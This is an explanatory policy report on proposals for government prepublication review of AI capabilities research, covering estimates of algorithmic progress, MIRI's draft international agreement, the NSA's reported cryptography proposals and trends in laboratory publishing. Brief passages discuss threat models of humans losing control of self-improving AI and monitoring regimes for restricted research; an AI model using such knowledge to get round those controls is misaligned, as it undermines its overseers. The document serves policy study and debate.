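# Government-Mandated Prepublication Review of AI Capabilities Research

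## What prepublication review is and why it is proposed for AI research

In prepublication review, a body examines a paper, a piece of code or a talk before its release and can request or order that it be changed, delayed or suppressed. Governments have tried versions of this in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. No government appears to run such a review for AI capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run, as opposed to making them safe. Some researchers and officials want governments to introduce one.

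Suppose a university researcher finds a training method that halves the cost of a capable model, so that a training run that used to occupy 1,000 specialised chips for three months now needs 500. Today she can put the paper and code online the same evening. Under mandatory review, she would first have to send both to a government agency and wait for its decision. The agency might clear the paper, tell her to cut the settings that make the method work, hold the paper for a year, or forbid it. It might also opt for managed access, where she publishes part of the result and gives the sensitive remainder only to approved people. Lawyers call an order that stops her before she publishes, rather than penalising her afterwards, a prior restraint.

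Prepublication review differs from several familiar practices. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other scientists whether a paper is correct and interesting, and an author it rejects can still post the paper elsewhere. Classification mostly covers information that the state produced or paid for, and it binds people who accepted secrecy in return for access, whereas the researcher above made no such agreement. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep methods from rivals for their own reasons, and sometimes redact other people's reports to do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed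 up other developers. No official ordered the redactions. Pre-release testing checks a finished model for dangerous abilities, while a prepublication reviewer reads about a technique that somebody may later build into a model.

### How AI research becomes public

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, which authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. A conference paper may follow months later. Authors also put code in public repositories. Some companies release model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Much of the remaining information comes out in blog posts and talks. A result can first become public through any of these channels.

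Muon, an optimizer, is a real example of how loose the order is. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released nanoGPT, code for training a small language model, and invited anyone to find the most efficient and fastest way to do it. Keller Jordan and others built Muon on a branch of that code. The standard optimizer, Adam, flattens each grid of a model's numbers into one long list, while Muon keeps the grid intact, which lets it change the numbers much more at each step without destabilizing training. The record training time for nanoGPT was 45 minutes in May 2024, and with later refinements to Muon it fell to 1.23 minutes.

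Muon is a training method that came out of an open coding contest. The citation given in its code repository is Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Muon*, a page on Jordan's website. Large developers adopted the method anyway. An essay by the researcher varunneal lists the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 as using it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites a finding that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam when developers balance model size and data for the best result. An agency waiting for a manuscript would have learned of this method late.

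### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that makes it possible to train a more capable model with the same computing power ("compute"), or an equally capable model with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress, along with better algorithms. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train this year would take about 167 of the same chips next year, 28 the year after and 5 the year after that.

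Sixfold is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then related capability to training compute:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is the compute used to train it, $k$ is how much capability rises with extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b / k)$. Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in compute and little else. The estimate used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family were built with the same methods. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $\exp(1.77)$,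 or about 6, each year.

Three families of four models each are weak evidence for such an important number. Two of the families give estimates of fourfold and fivefold. The third, Llama 3.1, gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues themselves find suspicious. Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several, some given as halving times, which the table converts to yearly factors.

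| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall in compute or cost | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Training compute for 231 language models, 2012–2023 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| Training compute for image recognition (same source) | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for cheaper hardware (same source) | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |

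The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, compared with a gain of two to six times from algorithms. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so methods supply a little over half of the gain, though the uncertainty range runs from a fifth to nearly all of it. Firmer estimates would need data from inside the laboratories. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training, and notes that laboratories rarely share such data.

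This matters to policy because governments have mostly tried to govern AI through chips. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so a state can count them and license their export. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that US chip controls and legal thresholds are both based on the assumption that scale is the key input to capability. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that needs that much compute this year will need about a sixth of it next year, and a model with the same abilities will then fall below the threshold.

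A cap on chips would also do little to stop new methods from being developed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original experiments had used. About half could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, a high-end AI chip. The experiments are growing about two and a half times larger each year, so a cap might block more of them in the future. Controlling publication is a natural next step, and Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments may need to restrict what developers can publish.

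### The case for review, premise by premise

The argument for reviewing capabilities research needs all of the following to hold.

1. Better methods, and not only more chips, drive AI progress.
2. Published methods spread to developers who would not soon have had them otherwise.
3. A reviewer can recognise the important methods before release.
4. Withholding those methods buys time, because others do not quickly rediscover or leak them.
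5. The time is worth what it costs.

The estimates above are good evidence that methods matter, whatever the exact rate. Barnett's catalogue is about the best available evidence that methods spread. It lists 17 methods for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five and took the other twelve from papers that anyone could read. The catalogue covers only open models, and it is harder to see what closed laboratories take from the public literature.

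Important methods are easier to recognise in hindsight than they would be during review. The gains from better algorithms are concentrated in a few changes, which would help a reviewer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the change from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An agency that caught a handful of papers a decade would have caught most of what mattered. But the researchers who introduced the Transformer trained their models on one machine with eight processors, and much of the design's advantage appears only at sizes that nobody had then tried. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A technique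 might save 10 per cent of the compute in a small training run and 75 per cent in one 100,000 times larger. A reviewer who saw only the small experiment would approve it for publication.

Even a method that people have used for two years can be hard to evaluate. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, on two language models and two image models. Given equal data, Muon did better in all 20 paired comparisons. Given equal training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the time. Jordan has said that he sees no relationship between a good-looking optimizer paper and an optimizer that works, and that he trusts only speed contests. This is a difficulty for a review agency, which would mostly be reading papers.

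The time gained by withholding a method depends on how fast the field is improving. If methods improve sixfold a year, halving the cost is equivalent to about four and a half months of ordinary progress. At the slower rate of 2.7 times a year, it is equivalent to a little over eight months. Withholding the university researcher's method would gain roughly that much time if nobody else found it and nothing further depended on it. Caputo doubts that such methods would stay secret. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within a few months, with little public information about how o1 worked. Caputo concludes that, outside some extremely narrow and dangerous domains, controls on ideas would be unlikely to last and their drawbacks would probably outweigh their benefits.

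The value of a few months' delay depends on which dangers one expects from faster progress. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, a US think tank that examined the letter's claims, thinks it plausible that defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered viruses would have less time to catch up, that developers could lose control of their models, and that one company could pull far ahead of everyone else. It also says these risks are hard to evaluate on existing evidence, and warns that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. Its advice on publication is still largely at odds with prepublication review. IFP wants companies to go back to publishing more about the science of AI, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020,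 except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

### Harmful content and acceleration

People tend to confuse two dangers in this debate. Some results give a malicious reader something to use directly, such as a recipe for a pathogen or a working attack on a cipher that banks rely on. Other results are harmful only because they make later AI systems stronger. Nobody can hurt anyone with the Muon code itself, so any harm would come from a model that another group later trains with it, if that model has abilities that its developers or the rest of society cannot yet handle. The most extreme concern is AI systems that build their own successors, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges might increase the risk of humans losing control.

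Existing review systems were developed to control harmful content. US nuclear law treats certain information as "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Biologists have rules for dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also produce results that do serious harm. Export law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". US policy distinguishes these restricted categories from fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Most academic work on training methods seems to belong in this last category.

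Acceleration does not fit these patterns well. A biologist can often report that a mutation matters without explaining how to make it, but in a paper on a training method, the method is the finding, so little remains once a reviewer removes it. There is also no natural list of topics to forbid, because almost any gain in efficiency speeds up AI development a little. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced this problem while drafting a definition for use in limiting companies' compute. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact classification, prefer to count too much rather than too little, and treat work that uses little compute as negligible. Ignoring such work makes sense when rationing compute but would be a mistake when reviewing papers, because a quarter of the methods in Barnett's catalogue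 took a negligible amount of computation to develop.

The benefits of AI capabilities research are also harder to separate from its dangers than those of pathogen research. The Simons Foundation reports that one exercise in training a small chatbot once cost $43,000 and now costs $48 with the Muon optimizer and its refinements. An agency that withheld such a method from frontier laboratories would also withhold it from students who could afford the training only at the lower price.

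## Who has asked for state review, and what they ask for

Three detailed proposals for state control over AI research share an author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that would ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists ways for countries to check whether others obey such an agreement, including prepublication review. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether US agencies could lawfully classify AI research, as they do nuclear research.

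The US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, has also drawn up proposals, though only for code-breaking. It is considering a rule that would give it a first look at important results, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Proposal | What it covers | Who reviews | What the reviewer can do | Penalty | Aim |
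|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Research on general training methods and AI chips | An international division, with an agency in each country | Monitor some research and ban the rest | Each country sets its own, possibly severe | Prevent superintelligence |
| Checks on compliance (Scher) | Results from people and organisations likely to do banned research | Inspectors under the agreement | Check results before publication | Not fixed; prison is plausible | Show each country that the others comply |
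| Classification (Mark and Scher) | AI research that agencies consider sensitive | US agencies | Keep findings secret until they declassify them | Similar to that for publishing other classified information | Keep methods from malicious actors and rival states |
| NSA proposals (Geo News) | Significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking | The NSA | See findings first; further powers unknown | Unknown | Protect encryption |

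### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement predicts that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, it will most likely cause a catastrophe. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and most of it concerns chips. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

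Scher and colleagues added limits on research because limits on chips become less effective as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as they assume, 16 chips could in five years do work that takes almost 3,900 today, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters until even home computers became dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less computing power. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it, but they see no way to stop superintelligence without it.

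Article VIII of the agreement defines restricted research, and it exists in two versions. The broader one is If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five categories:

- better methods for creating frontier models, whether they improve capability or efficiency
- methods for training across many scattered sites or on consumer hardware
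- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The version in the November 2025 report has four categories. It mentions approaches other than machine learning but does not list them separately. A new training method counts only if it would "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power required. The report explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The wording would matter to the author of an optimizer like Muon, because the website's version plainly covers a method that doubles efficiency, while under the report's version somebody would have to decide whether halving the computing power is dramatic.

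That job would fall to a Research Controls division within a new international body. The division would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under supervision, and banned research ("prohibited" in the November report). Countries would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could move them as the field changed. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, could veto the division's decisions. Scher and colleagues compare the division's role to that of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose officials make everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret.

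This comes close to prepublication review, but neither Article VIII nor Article IX requires an author to submit a manuscript and wait for an answer. The division would have access to controlled research, but the drafters do not say whether before or after publication. For banned research the timing hardly matters, because the author would already have broken the law by doing the work.

Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, a domestic agency in each country would stay in touch with researchers who work close to restricted topics and penalise those who violate the restrictions. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. If a researcher doing permitted work stumbled on a much cheaper training method, they could report it there, and the agency would contain the finding and inform the Research Controls division. Countries could check on one another by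 arranging interviews with researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. The version of Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends the monitoring to researchers' whereabouts.

Penalties would have to be proportionate but strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues think they may need to be severe, and point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. They expect enforcement to be feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A rule about publication would have to cover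 much of the larger group.

In the brief passage most relevant to a government acting today, Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic efforts to restrict research could start with publication and funding. They expect that pushing dangerous work outside accepted norms would have a real effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They do not describe how a publication rule would work.

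MIRI doubts that one country could achieve much alone for long. It estimates that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In MIRI's outline, the two countries would first track chips and research at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later agree to restrict research. MIRI accepts that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

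### Review as a check on compliance

Scher assumes that countries have already agreed to ban some AI research but do not trust each other to comply. The paper, from a workshop at a 2026 machine-learning conference in Seoul, describes 28 ways to check, including whistleblower rewards, polygraphs and sting operations.

Under the entry on prepublication review, organisations and researchers with the means to do banned work would submit their results to inspectors, who would check before publication that the work was not banned, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Scher cites the "born secret" rule and patent secrecy orders as precedents, but notes that computer scientists sometimes work partly in public, such as in open code repositories. They would have to stop doing so in high-risk categories, which would have prevented the developers of Muon from working as they did.

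Scher also considers requiring researchers to register their plans, so that inspectors could review them before the work begins. This would mainly keep people from doing banned research by accident. It would also remove that excuse, since any banned work would mean either that the inspectors had misjudged the plan or that the researcher had evaded registration, itself a flagrant violation. The proposal is modeled on the ethics boards that approve studies on human subjects and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of clinical trials, though Scher expects that automation could make the process much faster. The weakness of reviewing plans is that nobody can predict very well where a line of research will lead. Inspectors who review finished results have less to guess about, but by then the researchers and everyone they have told already know the method.

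Scher ranks registration of plans seventh and prepublication review eighth among the 12 mechanisms, out of 28, that apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. This ranking reflects an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks. The top-ranked mechanism is an AI system that would screen all of an organisation's code and flag violations without showing the code to human inspectors. It could catch a banned method when somebody wrote it, long before anyone drafted a paper, and would also catch methods that the organisation never meant to publish.

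A secret project would not submit its papers to anyone. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for the whole scheme. Many of the methods in Barnett's catalogue needed only a small cluster of chips, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

Scher sees criminal law as the main deterrent. If the research became illegal and disreputable, with prison a plausible penalty, Scher expects that most people and companies would comply and investment would shrink. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to roughly 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. For the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate is for a criminal ban on the research. A similar fall should not be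 expected from a review of papers, because a researcher whose paper failed review could still lawfully continue the work.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also implement them badly and damage research that the agreement was not meant to cover.

### Classifying AI research

Under the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, Congress would let certain agencies classify types of AI research, including research by people outside government. Anyone who published classified findings would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information, and researchers could release their findings once the government had declassified them. Dangerous research could continue in secret under this scheme, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop it. Mark and Scher want to keep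 dangerous methods from malicious actors and argue that classification would also help the United States stay ahead of its rivals. The MIRI agreement's drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead.

The precedent is nuclear physics, where scientists began withholding results before any government made them. Mark and Scher recount that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back several papers from 1940 onwards. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. This is a very good example of a withheld result slowing a rival, but it depended on the rival making a mistake, and Mark and Scher note that physicists had already published the basic science behind the bomb.

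Mark and Scher call classification a sound policy but do not specifically endorse making it a priority. They use it mainly to work out what a court might object to, and they expect judges to treat it as a prior restraint.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA's proposals followed months of private talks between the Trump administration and the frontier laboratories, which began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might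 steal it.

One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on such research since October. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. On November 30 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had recently paused too. On December 2 the NSA and US technology companies publicly warned that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost much of its value. On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's behest. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had yet reported the pause at Google. Reuters reported it three days later.

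In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. They have also restricted customers' ability to search for weaknesses in widely used cryptography. So the government already had a say in how these findings were published, without any formal rule.

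Reuters reported on December 6 that, besides the first look at findings, the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and limits on how far commercial users can use AI to search for weaknesses. The agency had shared its proposed rules with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them and how.

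A first look would let the agency see a result before others did, but the agency would need some further power to delay or suppress it. Clearances could be the harsher measure, because they determine who may do the research at all. The government often requires them of private employees on sensitive government projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and then lose the right to read it.

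Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast the same day that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He also described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, so he was not endorsing state review of AI research generally.

The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the anonymous sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to AI models in general, and Anthropic had paused only one line of research, so the comparison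 is a little unfair. It would be fair for code-breaking if a Chinese laboratory with models three months behind were working on the same problems.

On December 8 the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked companies to pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This conflicts with Reuters' sources, who say that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, but found it unclear whether every company complied. The NSA could truthfully say that it is not slowing AI as a whole even if it had asked for a pause in one field.

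All of these proposals concern code-breaking results, not capabilities research in general. They would not cover a new optimizer, even one used to train the next model that breaks a code. The NSA's role may be wider than these proposals. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". But this review applies to finished models, so an academic paper on training methods would not go through it.

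### The case against state control

Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions would leave Americans less safe. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If the government limits who may try, the flaws remain, and the next person to find one may be a criminal or a foreign spy. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much the same reason for testing their models on cryptography. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also say research controls would harm national security.

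Castro supports the argument with two episodes from cryptography, the NSA's field. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would have held the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a US standard for generating cryptographic keys in order to weaken it. The standards body withdrew the algorithm. Both episodes bear on who should review papers, though neither involved such a review. An agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about, so it has a conflict of interest in deciding whether the finder may publish.

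Castro favours responsible disclosure, which allows some delay because researchers normally tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. Here the fix is to replace the cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the details before then would help attackers. A supporter of open research could accept a delay of that length and still object to the NSA deciding who may do the research.

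Caputo argues more broadly against controlling ideas about AI. He grants that the approach has one attraction, which is that a government that controlled breakthroughs at the source could leave the people who use AI alone. But he thinks officials would struggle to know which information to control, especially if progress came from many groups trying different things. Requiring researchers to register every potential breakthrough would heavily burden innovation for an uncertain benefit, and would probably stifle useful work. Caputo also sees an extreme risk of abuse. He would put more effort into transparency and the government's own technical expertise.

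He also suggests patent buyouts, in which the state pays an inventor for the rights to an invention, as a possible way to control particularly dangerous advances while still rewarding their inventors. However, a patent normally makes the invention public, so a buyout would let the state restrict who uses a method but would not keep it secret.

Findings about code-breaking plausibly fall within the narrow exceptions Caputo allows, since a reviewer can tell what such a finding is about, but training methods fit those exceptions much less well.

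Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor training, and they propose narrow legal authority, oversight by several countries and transparency as safeguards. They mainly argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near will find this argument unconvincing.

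Caputo points out that rivals soon rediscover a secret method, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. The MIRI agreement addresses this problem better than a publication rule in one country, which comes with neither a ban abroad nor inspections. Under the agreement, DeepSeek could not lawfully have tried, because China would have banned the research too, and inspectors would have been watching its chips.

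## How much a review could slow AI progress when laboratories publish little

A prepublication review can only hold back work that somebody tries to publish. The laboratories with the strongest models now publish little about how they build them, so reviewers would probably see only a small share of the advances behind those models. Developers further behind take much more from the open literature, so a review would slow them more.

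### What frontier laboratories still disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had toughened its internal vetting and put a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. In effect, DeepMind now runs its own prepublication review, apparently to protect its competitive position.

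Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. The system cards they publish with new models mostly cover what a model can do and how the company tested it for dangers, so a rival would learn little from them about how to train a similar model.

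METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what laboratories don't publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each kind of training, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the analysis behind that last finding. METR adds that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the sensitive information.

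Anthropic said it withheld evidence about its pace of progress because the material "could accelerate other AI developers", the same reason an agency would give for holding a capabilities paper. Such evidence is much less useful to a rival than a training method, so it seems safe to assume that the company withholds its methods too. Other laboratories have similar arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared private information about their pace of progress, and each decided what METR could reveal.

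### Who writes the papers

Companies as a whole still publish. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* gives yearly counts of preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. The table's last column excludes papers with unknown author affiliations.

| Year | Academic | Industry | Mixed | Unknown | Share with industry authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 38% |
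| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 39% |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 37% |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 36% |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 35% |

The number of papers from industry alone more than tripled in four years, but industry's share of the total barely changed. Over a third of the 2025 papers are classed as unknown, so the small decline in the last column may not be real.

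The decline is clearer at conferences. At five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020, and suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and faster outlets.

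These counts mix Google with thousands of smaller firms. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study of start-ups, in which John Ioannidis of Stanford searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time up to 2025. He counted only papers on which a company researcher was first or corresponding author, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the 317 companies wrote about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results, so it understates what start-ups disclose.

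The companies have little reason to publish more. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out in the same article that a drug company can patent what it publishes, while an AI company usually gains little from publishing. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody has paid Google to use it, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta.

When laboratories publish little, most papers sent for review would come from universities. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies, although Google and Microsoft were the two largest single publishers. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by their number of papers on language models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon led in the early years,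 but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang had overtaken many of the companies.

### Where the advances come from

A count of papers gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining methods is more useful because Barnett worked backwards from finished models to the papers that introduced their methods. For each paper, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in it. A cap on that total, set at the amount used to train GPT-2, would have allowed about half of the methods, roughly the same share as the cap of eight H100s.

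Barnett labels seven of the 36 methods as academic and the rest as industry. Five of the seven academic methods needed less than three H100s' worth of hardware. They include AdamW, the optimizer that Muon competes with, and FlashAttention, a faster way to do the central calculation in a Transformer. Universities are therefore a real but minor source of advances, and they may become less important as experiments grow. If the trend in the catalogue continues, the median experiment in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, more than most academic groups can get.

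The catalogue also lists each method's authors, and their employers show that the source of published methods has changed. Eight of the methods came from Google (including DeepMind) or OpenAI, and the newest of those dates from May 2023. Of the twelve methods published since then, Meta and DeepSeek together developed eight, universities two, and Microsoft and a company in Singapore one each. Google and OpenAI probably kept inventing methods after May 2023 but stopped describing them in public. Developers also cite their own work more readily than other people's, which would exaggerate the pattern.

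Barnett could list only public methods, so the catalogue cannot show what share of all advances the closed laboratories keep to themselves. It also leaves out failed experiments, the cost of confirming that a method works at larger scale, and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

Another limit is that Barnett counts each method once, however much it helped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, estimates how much each method contributed. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach some level of performance, a better one needs $C / f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the gain. For most methods the gain is about the same in small and large training runs, but for a few it grows with the size of the run.

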